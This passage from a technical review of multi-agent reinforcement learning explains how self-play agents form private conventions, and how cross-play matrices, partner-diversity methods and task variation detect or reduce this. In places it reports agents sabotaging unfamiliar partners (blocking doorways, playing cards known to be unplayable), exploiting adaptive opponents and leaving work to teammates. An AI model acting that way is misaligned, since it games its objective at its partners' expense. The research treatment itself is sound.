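To find out how far a team's agents have come to depend on one another, a developer has to compare how they score together (self-play) and how they score with agents they were not trained with (cross-play). The self-play score alone does not show this dependence.

### How a private convention forms

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull a lever without communicating. If they pull the same one, they receive its payoff; otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1.0 and the tenth pays 0.9.

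The expected reward for pulling a lever is its payoff multiplied by the chance that the partner pulls it too. Suppose that early in training both agents happen to pull lever 3 on 19% of attempts and each of the other nine on 9%. Lever 3 then earns 0.19 on average, the other 1.0 levers earn 0.09 each, and the 0.9 lever earns 0.081. Training makes both agents more likely to pull lever 3, which raises its expected reward further, until they pull it every time and score 1.0. A second run with different random numbers may settle on lever 7 in the same way and also score 1.0, but an agent from the first run paired with one from the second would then score 0 because they pull different levers.

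If a run settles on lever k with probability qₖ, and that lever pays rₖ, the average score between separate runs is

Σ qₖ² rₖ

With nine equally likely levers, this is 9 × (1/9)² × 1, or about 0.11. Agents that pulled the 0.9 lever would score 0.9 with any partner that did the same, but self-play steers them away from it because a pair trained together scores 0.1 less with it than with any of the other levers. Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, changes the training objective so that agents choose the 0.9 lever.

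The score of 0.11 is an average over pairings. Two separately trained teams score 1 together if they pick the same lever and 0 if they don't, so a test with only two teams would miss the problem one time in nine. Four teams would all pick the same lever by chance only once in 729 tests.

The same thing happens in much larger games. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, players see their partner's cards but not their own, and give each other hints about what to play. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with an existing self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 when paired with copies of themselves and 2.52 when paired with each other. One agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but an agent from another run took the hint as an instruction to play the second card.

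### The cross-play matrix

To look for such conventions systematically, a developer trains the same team several times and enters the results in a square table, the cross-play matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the score when the first agent comes from run i and the second from run j. Entries on the diagonal are self-play scores, and the rest are cross-play scores. If D is the mean of the diagonal and O is the mean of the other entries, the relative loss is

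(D − O) / D

For the lever game this is (1 − 0.11) / 1, or 89%, and for the Hanabi agents it is also 89%.

The measure comes from Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, who called the effect joint-policy correlation. They trained pairs of agents in small grid worlds, where each agent had its own network and treated the other as part of its surroundings. In their game of laser tag, an agent earns a point by hitting the other twice with a beam. On the smallest of three maps, agents that had learned together earned 30.44 points between them, while agents from separate runs earned 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On the larger maps, where each agent saw less of the whole, the reported losses were 62.5% and 71.7%. (The means printed for the middle map, 23.06 and 9.06, actually give 60.7%.)

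In laser tag, each agent scores by hitting the other, so it isn't a team game, and these losses show how far agents had adapted to one opponent as much as to a partner. Still, the training partner does seem to cause the losses, because when Lanctot and colleagues trained agents against a mixture of earlier policies, cross-play scores on the largest map rose from 5.71 to 15.90, while self-play scores fell slightly, from 20.15 to 18.72.

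The following matrix is an invented example. It shows the percentage of requests for which the finished program passes the hidden tests, for the planner and coder of a software team after four training runs.

| | Coder 1 | Coder 2 | Coder 3 | Coder 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner 1 | 82 | 76 | 34 | 38 |
| Planner 2 | 78 | 80 | 30 | 36 |
| Planner 3 | 36 | 32 | 80 | 74 |
| Planner 4 | 38 | 32 | 72 | 78 |

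Here D is 80 and O is 48, so the relative loss is (80 − 48) / 80, or 40%. But no pairing scores close to 48. Runs 1 and 2 work well together, as do runs 3 and 4, and every other combination scores between 30 and 38. The most likely explanation is that there are two conventions and two runs found each one. A new partner would then do either nearly as well as the old one or less than half as well, which you can't see from the average.

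Very different matrices can have the same loss. Suppose runs 1 to 3 score 80 in every combination with each other, while run 4 scores 80 with its own teammates and 16 with any other run. Run 4 takes part in six of the twelve cross-play entries, so O is (6 × 80 + 6 × 16) / 12, which is 48 again. Here three runs share a convention and run 4 has its own. If run 4 also scored 16 with its own teammates, D would fall to 64 and the loss to 25%, but the matrix would show no sign of incompatible conventions, only that run 4 had trained badly and lowered the score of every pair it joined. Free-riding can produce a checkerboard pattern, in which a pairing fails only when both agents leave the work to the other.

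### What the relative loss can hide

Weak runs distort real comparisons too, because they affect a larger share of cross-play scores than of self-play scores. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, found three noticeably weak runs among the eight they trained with one version of their code. Those three produced 3 of the 8 self-play scores but were in 18 of the 28 possible pairs of different runs. For another of their training methods in Hanabi, Hu and colleagues raised the cross-play average from 17.65 to 21.09 by leaving out only the worst of twelve agents. It is therefore best to check self-play first, as Wolski and colleagues did when they trained 22 versions of their code and dropped 11 for poor self-play before comparing the rest.

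The entries in a matrix are also not independent, because each run appears in many of them. Eight runs produce 56 cross-play entries but can form only four pairs with no run in common. Wolski and colleagues calculate their margins of error from these separate pairs, since treating all the entries as independent would make the result look more certain than it is. The four runs in the invented example form only two separate pairs, which is enough to reveal a serious problem but not to measure its size.

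Dividing by D makes the relative loss hard to interpret when scores can be negative. If a team loses points for mistakes, cross-play may average below zero and the relative loss may exceed 100%. Adding 100 points to every score would shrink the relative loss without changing what any agent does. The difference, D − O, avoids this problem because the added points cancel.

A team with a loss close to zero may still do badly with outside partners, because all runs of one training method may arrive at the same convention. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, tested a Hanabi method that keeps agents' choices more random during training. Its agents scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.43 in cross-play, a loss of 0.2%. They scored 11.64 with bots trained on records of human games and 4.41 with a bot that follows conventions used by human players.

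Wolski and colleagues got a more reassuring result with partners that differed less. They compared 11 versions of the code for Other-Play that differed in details such as the type of network and the learning-rate schedule. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, agents averaged 4.89 with agents from other runs of the same version and 4.85 with agents from different versions. For this method and game, different random seeds were a fair substitute for separate implementations. But Other-Play is designed to discourage arbitrary conventions, so ordinary self-play might be more sensitive to such details. Testing with partners of a different origin still requires a separate set of held-out agents.

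### Too few situations in training

Cross-play can also fail when the agents have no incompatible conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a variant of the Cat & Dog game. Instead of switching a light on or off, Alice presses one of several buttons, each of which can light one of two numbered bulbs. An odd-numbered bulb always means one animal and an even-numbered bulb the other. Bob sees the bulb and only has to learn this rule, so the pair does not need to agree on anything in advance.

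Ten pairs trained in self-play did badly when their members were paired with partners from other pairs. Each Alice had come to favour certain buttons, so each Bob had learned what only a few bulbs meant and had no useful response to the rest. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random got perfect scores with all ten Alices.

Gessler and colleagues suspected that the same weakness explained many failures in Overcooked, a popular test in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a small kitchen. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so they have little need to exchange information. But one pair may leave plates on a counter where another pair never puts them, and an agent that has not seen plates there may stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion.

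To test this explanation, the researchers trained ten pairs separately, then let agents from different pairs cook together and saved every tenth state of the kitchen. They then trained each pair separately again, starting its practice games from the saved states, and repeated this cycle ten times. Agents from different pairs never learned together, so they could not agree on a convention. The saved states only gave them practice in situations that unfamiliar partners create. The table gives the self-play and cross-play scores and the relative losses calculated from them.

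| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play / cross-play | Loss | Varied starts: self-play / cross-play | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 1% | 259 / 255 | 2% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 0% | 277 / 276 | 0% |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 55% | 269 / 198 | 26% |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 31% | 200 / 193 | 4% |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 64% | 184 / 140 | 24% |

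Training from varied starting states almost eliminated the loss in Forced Coordination and more than halved it in the two other kitchens where it was large. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of situations causes most of the gap in Overcooked. The evidence supports this, but the agents still lose about a quarter of their score in two kitchens, for reasons that are unclear. The saved states also came from the same ten runs that later supplied the test partners, so the experiment is better evidence about what caused the failures than about how the retrained agents would do with entirely unfamiliar partners.

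Gessler and colleagues then built OvercookedV2, in which conventions matter more. Only one cook can see which recipe customers want, and wrong deliveries can lose points. In the "grounded" kitchens, a cook can accept a penalty to press a button that reveals the recipe to its partner. The "test-time" kitchens have no such button, but a signal confirms each correct delivery, so partners can work out a code as they go. In the "demo" kitchens, a cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner uses. Instead of relying on these methods, self-play agents often invented their own signals, such as placing a particular ingredient on the middle counter. With unfamiliar partners, they stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish.

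Chirra and colleagues later made agents for these kitchens in a different way, by asking language models to write each cook's policy as a program and improve it over up to two hours. They told the models to make each program work with independently written partners, but the models could test it only with its own partner. The table gives self-play and then cross-play scores for GPT-6 Astra's programs and for Gessler and colleagues' agents.

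| Kitchen | Self-play training | Self-play with varied starts | Programs by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 138 / 137 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 152 / 150 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 161 / 155 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 214 / 177 |
| Demo, simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 198 / 191 |
| Demo, wide | 195 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 213 / 211 |

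Training from varied starting situations helped substantially only in the simple demo kitchen. A developer can use the same method to diagnose why agents do worse with partners they were not trained with. If it closes the gap, the agents probably lacked experience, and if the gap remains, they probably follow different conventions.

The programs almost closed the gap in most kitchens, but in the wide test-time kitchen GPT-6 Astra still lost 37 points and Claude Opus 5 lost 89. Models may find compatible solutions partly because they learned from similar text. Memory of the benchmark seems a less likely explanation, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens when asked.

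Chirra and colleagues also changed the goal while keeping each model, its tools and its time budget the same. When the goal was to maximise the self-play score, more capable models scored higher in self-play but had a larger gap between their self-play and cross-play scores. When the goal was to work with independent partners, more capable models did better in cross-play too. Greater ability therefore does not protect a team from overfitting, because a more capable system may just find more specialised conventions when only the team's own score counts.

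### Fixed line-ups

Agents can also succeed while taking almost no notice of each other if every game starts the same way. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, was for years the standard test of cooperative reinforcement learning. Each agent controls one unit in a battle against the computer, and in each scenario the same units start in the same places. If neither the start nor the course of a game is random, a team can play optimally by following a fixed list of moves.

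*SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) measured how close SMAC came to this extreme by training agents that received only the current time step and their own identity, with no information about allies or enemies. On several maps these agents won as often as agents with full observations, and on others they still won many games. They failed to learn a good policy on only four of the 14 maps.

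In a second check, the researchers tested what trained teams had learned by hiding every observation and trying to predict the network's estimates of future reward from the time step alone. The error was only about 5 to 10% of the average estimate for most of a game, so the observations evidently added little.

A memorised routine depends indirectly on what the partner does. An agent that always retreats at step 20 may rely on a teammate to draw the enemy's fire at step 21. With a teammate that is slower or follows a different routine, the agent would still retreat at step 20, because it never learned to check what its teammate was doing.

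SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues' successor to the benchmark, draws the units and their starting positions at random for each game and gives different kinds of unit their own sight and attack ranges. Agents that saw only the time step failed to learn a good policy on any of its maps. SMACv2 is therefore a better test of whether agents respond to their surroundings, but it randomises the units, not the policies that control them, so an agent can cope with every line-up and still depend on teammates from its own training run.

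A similar check would work for language models. If the software team trained only on requests for one kind of website, the coder could learn to write that website from memory and ignore the plan. A developer could check for this by giving the coder a plan written for a different request. If the programs still passed the tests for the original request as often as before, the coder would not be using the plan, and good results with a new planner would be weak evidence that the two cooperate.

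### Roles that agents cannot exchange

In the previous section's Plan-Path task, one language model writes programs that search for a route, and another checks the results and gives the moves. With each model in its trained role, the 1.7B team solved 96.0% of tasks. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the models' roles, the team solved only 6.0%, less than the 10.0% solved by an untrained team.

This is strong evidence of specialisation, but it does not show that the agents had overfitted to each other, because each kept the same partner after the exchange and only its role changed. A specialist may do very badly in another role and still work well with any competent partner in its own.

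To tell the two apart, a developer would keep the roles fixed and pair the program writer from one training run with the checker from another. A score near 96% would mean that the agents had specialised without coming to depend on particular partners. A score near 6% would suggest that they had also developed private conventions, such as the format in which programs report a route. The result of Zhao and colleagues' exchange is compatible with either outcome.

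The exchange matters most for systems that may have to reassign roles, for instance if the coder must stand in for an unavailable tester. A developer learns nothing from it when one shared model fills both roles, because exchanging identical weights changes nothing. Such a team would pass even if it depended heavily on having a copy of itself as a partner.

### When agents do not overfit

In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) question whether agents need varied partners in training. They used a version of the Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Challenge (HeMAC) with two drones and two observers. The drones chase moving targets, and the observers make targets visible to drones that are too far away to see them.

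LeRoy and Kolb compared three kinds of training. In the simplest, both drones shared one network and both observers shared another. In independent PPO, or IPPO, each agent had its own network and learned alongside the same three teammates throughout. In rotation training, each position had three policies, one trained with PPO, one with DQN and one with A2C, and the system drew one policy for each position at the start of every episode. They tested the PPO policies from rotation training so that the comparison with IPPO involved the same type of agent.

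The test with an unfamiliar teammate replaced one randomly chosen agent in each episode with a policy trained by a fourth algorithm, DDQN. The table gives mean rewards and standard deviations.

| Training | Familiar teammates | One unfamiliar teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Shared networks | −4.20 ± 24.71 | 6.00 ± 35.93 |
| IPPO | 125.06 ± 141.62 | 129.38 ± 153.70 |
| Rotation training | 153.38 ± 157.39 | 174.52 ± 180.29 |

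IPPO's performance did not drop when a teammate changed. Rotation training had a higher mean, but LeRoy and Kolb do not consider the difference significant. It also took 9 million training steps instead of 3 million, because each of the three policies needed 3 million. A small gap between results with familiar and unfamiliar teammates does not by itself show that a team plays well. The shared networks did about equally badly with both because they had not learned the game.

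The IPPO result is counter-evidence, but it covers only a mild change. Three of the four agents stayed the same in every test, and all the unfamiliar ones came from a single algorithm. The comparison with rotation training is less informative than it looks, because LeRoy and Kolb base their judgement on overlapping standard deviations, which measure how much the results vary, not how uncertain the means are. If those standard deviations are for single episodes, a 45-point difference would be significant at the 5% level with about 106 test episodes per method. Showing whether rotation training reliably helps would also take several separate training runs of each method.

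LeRoy and Kolb suggest that IPPO avoids overfitting because the teammates keep changing as they learn, which prevents an agent from developing conventions that work only with those teammates. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agents in laser tag also learned alongside each other with separate networks, and they lost between a third and nearly three quarters of their reward when paired with partners from other runs.

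The task is a more likely explanation. In HeMAC, a drone sees a target as soon as a nearby observer spots it, so the two don't have to agree on what a signal means. Agents also receive role-specific rewards, so each depends less on how its teammates behave. Lanctot and colleagues found much the same in two of their other games, where agents from separate runs lost only 0.3% when the task was to collect apples and 2.2% when both had to reach their destinations.

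Overfitting is also less likely when a task has few good solutions, as in the Cramped Room kitchen, or when something in the task favours one of them. In the lever game, if training led 70% of runs to the same 1.0 lever and spread the rest over the other eight, the average score between runs would rise from 0.11 to about 0.50. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), agents from five separate self-play runs, trained to transfer from Boston to Singapore, drove about as successfully and realistically with each other as with copies of themselves. Lanes and junctions may favour certain ways of driving, leaving less room for arbitrary choices than a card game does.

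Agents that have never trained together have had no chance to develop a private convention. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) describes Hanabi teams that combined one Grok 3 Mini agent with one to four o4-mini agents. With copies of themselves, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and o4-mini averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored between the two, although the evidence is preliminary. Different models can still bring incompatible habits from their earlier training, as the Cat & Dog game showed, so a lack of joint training makes incompatibility less likely but doesn't rule it out.

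### Symptoms and tests

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| High self-play scores, with some pairs of runs working well and others failing | Incompatible conventions | Fill in a cross-play matrix with several runs and inspect the individual entries |
| One run scores badly with every partner, including its own | Failed training | Check self-play scores before comparing runs |
| Agents stall or repeat actions in situations that their own team rarely creates | Too few situations met in training | Retrain from varied starting states and see whether the gap closes |
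| Scores hardly change when agents lose sight of their teammates | A memorised routine for a fixed line-up | Hide observations or mismatch messages, then vary the line-up and starting positions |
| The team collapses when two members exchange roles | Specialisation, possibly with private conventions | Keep the roles and bring in one agent from another run |
| Runs of one method work well together but fail with outside partners | A convention common to all runs of that method | Test with agents from other methods and developers |

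## Varying the partners and tasks met in training

An agent trained with only one partner has no incentive to learn to work with others. A developer can change this by varying the partners, as the rotation training in HeMAC did on a small scale, or by keeping one partner and varying the task.

### Fictitious co-play

Strouse and colleagues introduced fictitious co-play, the usual starting point for later methods, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). It works as follows:

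1. Train several teams separately in self-play, each from a different random seed.
2. Save copies of their agents at several points in training. The early copies serve as weak partners and the final ones as strong partners.
3. Freeze all the copies and train one new agent to get the highest average score with them, drawing a partner at random for each game.

Because the partners are frozen, they cannot drift towards the new agent's habits, and the new agent has to do all the adapting.

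In games like the lever game, meeting many partners in training helps only if the agent can learn something about its partner before the choice matters. Suppose the frozen partners are spread evenly over the nine levers that pay 1.0. In a single round, the new agent can't tell which partner it has, so it scores about 0.11 on average whichever of those levers it pulls. Over ten rounds with the same partner, it can see which lever the partner pulls first and copy that choice, for an expected total of about 9.1.

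In the original trials, people playing Overcooked scored higher with fictitious co-play agents than with self-play agents, and preferred them as partners. Later comparisons are less favourable to fictitious co-play. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) paired 80 people with several kinds of agent in two Overcooked kitchens. Fictitious co-play agents trained for those kitchens scored lower than agents trained with E3T, a self-play method that makes the training partner partly random and teaches the agent to predict its partner's actions. They also scored lower than agents that Jha and colleagues had trained on varied tasks but not in either kitchen. On 100 unfamiliar kitchens, fictitious co-play and E3T agents both scored zero.

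### Similar partners and sabotage

Fictitious co-play relies on random seeds to produce different partners, but separate runs may all find the same strategy. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, cooks can carry onions around a central counter or pass them across it. Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found in *ROTATE* that ordinary self-play produced cooks that carry onions around the counter, and they had to add rewards for passing to get cooks that pass them across. Early copies from self-play runs add clumsier versions of the same strategy, which prepare an agent for less skilled partners but not for partners that use a different strategy.

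Diversity objectives address this by rewarding partners for being different. Some reward randomness in a partner's actions or differences between the courses of its games, though such partners may differ only in ways that don't matter to a teammate, such as which of two equally short paths they take. Adversarial diversity uses a stricter test, which is whether partners need different teammates. It trains several teams to maximise

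average score within teams − average score between teams

Two teams that score 100 internally and 60 when mixed have a gap of 40. They could increase the gap by finding incompatible ways to cook, but it is easier for each agent to learn its own partner's opening moves and block the doorway whenever a partner does anything else. The mixed score then falls to 0 and the gap rises to 100, although both teams still cook the same way.

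Several groups have observed such sabotage. In Hanabi, for example, agents learned to play cards they knew were unplayable once they recognised that their partner was unfamiliar. An agent gains little from training with these partners, because after its first unexpected move nothing it does earns a reward. Partners in real use are also unlikely to behave this way.

### ROTATE: partners chosen to expose weaknesses

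ROTATE generates partners one at a time, looking for those with which the current agent does much worse than it could. It measures this with cooperative regret. Let B(s) be the expected score from state s when a teammate plays with its best response, the policy that does best with that teammate. Let E(s) be the score when the same teammate plays with the agent in training. The regret is

regret(s) = B(s) − E(s)

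If a coder passes 50% of the hidden tests with our planner but could pass 80% with a suitable one, the regret is 30 points. A coder that passes 20% with every planner has a regret of zero, because no other planner would raise its score.

However, a partner that produces high regret is not necessarily useful. Wang and colleagues give a small example in which a teammate has two actions. After the first, the team earns 5 whatever the agent does. After the second, the team earns 1 if the agent chooses correctly and 0 otherwise. Only the second action can produce regret, so a teammate trained to maximise regret chooses it, even though the team would be better off with the first.

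The remedy is to add a bonus for competence, λ times the teammate's score with its best response. Wang and colleagues proved that a teammate that maximises regret plus this bonus has a best-response score of at least

[λ / (λ + 1)] × R_max + [1 / (λ + 1)] × R_min

where R_max is the highest score any teammate can reach with its best response, and R_min is the lowest score any teammate can produce with the current agent. If these are 100 and 0, λ = 1 guarantees a score of 50 and λ = 3 guarantees 75.

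This guarantee covers only games played from the start, so sabotage is still possible later in a game. Wang and colleagues describe a robot cook that works well in a narrow kitchen but stops for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. The robot's best partner stays far enough away, so the pair gets a full score and the bonus does not penalise the robot. But an agent in training that steps too close gets nothing from then on.

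ROTATE therefore measures regret and competence from the states that arise during games, as well as from the start. Its full objective for a new teammate is

J = 2 × mean of [B(s) − E(s)] over both kinds of game
 + λ₁ × mean of B(s) over games with the agent in training
 + λ₂ × mean of B(s) over games with the best response

Half the states in the first mean come from each kind of game. In a state after the robot stops, B(s) and E(s) are both zero, so the state adds no regret and lowers the competence bonus. If the teammate instead follows an unfamiliar but workable convention, B(s) stays high while E(s) is low, so the objective rewards this behavior.

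Training then repeats the following loop:

1. Freeze the agent. Train a new teammate to maximise J, together with its best response. To measure what is still possible at each point, let the best response take over from states that the agent reached, and the agent take over from states that the best response reached.
2. Add the finished teammate to a collection of all earlier ones.
3. Freeze the teammates and train the agent with partners drawn evenly from the collection, so that it doesn't forget how to work with the earlier ones.

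Wang and colleagues tested the method in the five standard Overcooked kitchens and in Level-Based Foraging, where two agents collect apples on a grid. The 9 to 13 test partners for each task came from self-play with varied seeds and rewards, from an adversarial diversity method called BRDiv, and from hand-written programs. The table compares ROTATE with fictitious co-play, BRDiv, CoMeDi (a diversity method with some protection against sabotage) and minimax training, in which partners try to lower the team's score. Foraging scores are percentages of apples collected. The last column gives ROTATE's score with the test partner it did worst with, as a share of the best score known for that partner.

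| Task | ROTATE | Fictitious co-play | BRDiv | CoMeDi | Minimax | ROTATE, worst partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 89.5 | 77.9 | 77.2 | 85.8 | 19.0 | 79% |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 129.0 | 100.3 | 145.2 | 107.9 | 34% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 181.6 | 175.0 | 168.3 | 258.6 | 56% |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 72.1 | 44.8 | 71.7 | 64.6 | 39% |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 78.3 | 66.8 | 111.6 | 77.9 | 42% |
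| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 83.1 | 87.2 | 103.5 | 36.3 | 47% |

ROTATE had the highest average on every task except Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can reach everything it needs and an agent that has learned to expect no help does well. Its lead over CoMeDi was small in two kitchens. In four of the five kitchens, ROTATE still reached less than half of the best known score with at least one competent partner (last column). Fictitious co-play did best with test partners from self-play, which resemble those it trains on.

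In a small matrix game with an explicit sabotage action, teammates trained on regret from the start of the game almost always chose that action in over a third of situations, while ROTATE's teammates almost never did. The refinement mattered less in the six standard tasks, where adding the simpler competence bonus, measured only from the start, narrowed the gap to ROTATE on four. The best size for the bonus also varied by task, with very cooperative teammates making the best training partners in three tasks and moderately cooperative ones in the other three.

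ROTATE found kinds of partner that self-play had missed. In Counter Circuit, some of the partners it generated passed onions across the counter, and others did the whole job alone. When paired with agents trained to imitate human players, ROTATE's agents reached 61% to 87% of the imitators' own self-play score in the five kitchens, compared with 24% to 66% for fictitious co-play. ROTATE's main drawback is the computation it needs, because every pass through the loop trains a new teammate and its best response from scratch.

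### Partners that adapt

ROTATE's teammates choose their actions from the current state alone, so they never change their habits in response to the agent. People adapt to their partners, and so do language models that keep a record of earlier work. If both partners adapt, each may switch to the other's approach at the same time, and they still fail to coordinate. Training two adaptive agents together exposes them to this problem, but they can also settle on a convention that other partners don't share.

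*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training agents in levels. Its version of Overcooked has three recipes that all need an ingredient from each side of a divided kitchen, so the cooks must choose the same recipe without talking. A pair plays five games in a row.

- **Level 0** agents are hand-written programs that each pursue one fixed recipe.
- **Level 1** agents train with frozen level-0 agents and learn to follow whichever recipe their partner pursues.
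- **The level-2** agent, the one for actual use, trains with ten frozen level-1 agents and learns to work with partners that respond to it.

Biswas and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, no arbitrary signal can develop at any level. One assumption is that a single policy can do as well with each training partner as a specialist would. This is a strong assumption because an agent needs time to find out who its partner is, and it is false in the one-round lever game. The experimental results still fit the conclusion. Agents that learned together succeeded in every game with their training partners but in only 18.75% of games with agents from other runs. Success among nested agents fell less with new partners, by 5 to 28 percentage points.

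The gain comes mainly from the choice of partners rather than the network design. Biswas and colleagues trained six network designs either with fixed partners only or with adaptive partners, then tested them with level-1 partners from new seeds. The designs succeeded in 35% to 63% of games after training with fixed partners, and in 68% to 92% after training with adaptive ones. The level-1 agents had learned to wait, choosing a recipe after their fixed partner in 85.5% of games. The level-2 agent learned to lead, and chose first in 79.6%. An agent that has trained only with followers may clash with a partner that also leads, such as another copy of itself.

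A harder version has six recipes and three types of partner, each able to make only two of them. The level-2 agent learned to pick up one ingredient and watch how its partner responded. Partners that could use the ingredient picked up its counterpart after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for the others. The agent succeeded in 77% of games. The other designs succeeded in 28% to 41%, but Biswas and colleagues gave them no nested training in this setting, so the comparison doesn't show how much the agent's design contributed.

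They also tested a language model, GPT-6.1, without training it on the game. The model received a written description of the kitchen and a summary of the earlier games with the same partner, and chose from high-level actions such as "chop". It succeeded in every game with fixed partners. It succeeded in 89% of games with adaptive partners of equal abilities, better than NestRL's 82%, because it could pick any recipe and the partner would follow. Its success rate fell to 33% with adaptive partners of unequal abilities.

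GPT-6.1 did learn something about these partners, since its success rate rose from 16% in the first game to 46% in the fifth. NestRL also had the advantage of training with 30 partners of the same three types. But a perfect record with fixed partners did not predict the failure. A test of a planner with new coders should therefore include some coders that adjust to the plans they receive and some that can't do part of the work.

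NestRL also did well with people. In a study with 25 participants, it completed 79.6% of dishes, compared with 52.0% for PACE, an earlier method that trains an agent to identify its partner. NestRL improved over the five games, while PACE did not.

### Working out who the partner is during play

An agent that has met many partners still has to recognise what a new one is doing. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to do this from a record of recent games. They treat it as a prediction problem:

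1. Create partners with hidden preferences by giving each one extra rewards or penalties for certain events, such as picking up a dish or standing still.
2. Train a best response to each partner, and keep 36 pairs that behave differently from one another.
3. Record games played by these pairs.
4. Show the transformer several games with one partner and a separate situation, and train it to predict what that partner's best response would do there.

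When deployed, the agent starts with an empty record and adds each game as it finishes, keeping only the last five. Its weights don't change. The agent performed worse with longer records, probably because old games no longer reflected how the partner was responding.

With unfamiliar partners in five kitchens, CooT averaged 68.8 points, or 57% of what the partners' best responses achieved. HSP, which trains one agent by reinforcement learning, averaged 56.2 points, or 44%. Both methods drew their training partners from the same population, so CooT's advantage came from how it learns. Its lead was largest in a kitchen where it scored 101.9 and HSP scored 55.0. But a network that imitated the best responses without a record of past games scored 99.0 there, so the record added little. The record seems to have mattered more in a kitchen with several recipes, where that network scored 9.0, compared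 with 46.0 for CooT and 29.4 for HSP.

CooT took about 15 games to reach its full performance with a new partner. When the researchers switched partners without notice, it recovered within one to six games. These delays may be acceptable in a long-running software team, but not with a partner that the agent meets only once. The test partners had the same kinds of hidden preference as the training partners, so these results don't show how CooT would handle a partner whose behaviour has some other cause.

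A study with 36 people is better evidence on that point. They played in the Coordination Ring kitchen, where HSP had scored slightly higher than CooT with simulated partners, 41.1 to 38.3. With people, the order reversed. CooT scored 63.5 and HSP 40.5, and half of the participants chose CooT as the best of four partners.

Training can discourage this kind of inference if it labels the partners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents played half of their games with another learning agent and half with simple fixed strategies drawn at random, and had to infer from the moves what they were facing. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with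 each other. When the researchers identified the opponent at the start, or removed the fixed strategies, the agents ended up defecting.

Weis and colleagues traced the cooperation to the agents' attempts to exploit each other. An agent that adapts to its opponent can be exploited, and a new agent trained against a frozen adaptive one learned to push it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two agents with this ability trained together, both became more cooperative.

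These agents had separate rewards, so the result does not directly apply to a team with a fully shared reward, where an agent gains nothing by exploiting a teammate. But some joint training methods, such as AT-GRPO, also reward each agent for its own work, and an agent could then learn to leave the harder work to a teammate that readily adapts.

### Varying the task instead of the partner

Jha and colleagues took the opposite approach, which they call cross-environment cooperation. They trained one agent in self-play, with no other partners, but changed the task in every game.

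The first test was a simple game in which two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points when they stand on different green squares. If the squares never move, a self-play pair may learn that the red agent goes up and the blue agent goes down, which fails when the red agent meets a blue partner that goes up. If the squares and starting positions change every time, no such rule works, and the agents have to respond to where they and their partner are. Agents trained on varied layouts scored 0.931 on an unseen layout with partners from other training runs, compared with about 0.955 for perfect play. Fictitious co-play agents did better than self-play agents with new partners on the layout they trained on, but failed when the squares moved.

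Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens for Overcooked, and kept the five standard kitchens for testing. Agents trained in the generated kitchens did better with unfamiliar partners in the standard five than self-play, fictitious co-play and E3T agents that had trained in those five. Further practice in one kitchen raised the agents' score there but made them worse in others.

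In the study with 80 people, these agents scored lower than E3T, but participants rated them as more adaptive and less frustrating. The agents also collided with people less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that keeping out of a partner's way is a general norm that works in any kitchen, and that it may lower the score somewhat when the person plays badly.

The fictitious co-play and E3T agents each trained in a single kitchen. The comparison therefore shows that training with one partner in many kitchens can beat training with many partners in one kitchen, but not what many partners would add if the kitchens varied too. In an earlier study by Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), agents trained on varied kitchens did poorly with new partners in unfamiliar kitchens. Jha and colleagues point out that this study's generator could produce impossible kitchens, which may explain the difference in results.

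Varying the task removes only conventions that depend on the task. "Red goes up" stops working when the squares move, but the planner's asterisk for optional steps works on every request, so varied requests would not remove that habit and might strengthen it. Teams that communicate in text can develop many such habits, so task variety is less promising for them than for silent cooks.

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, through self-play on several games: noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a small version of Hanabi. They then used it without further training in two existing multi-agent systems, MAD, where agents debate an answer, and AutoGen, where they work on it together. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions.

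| Setting | Original model | After training on all three games | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 60.74 | 62.79 | 2.05 |
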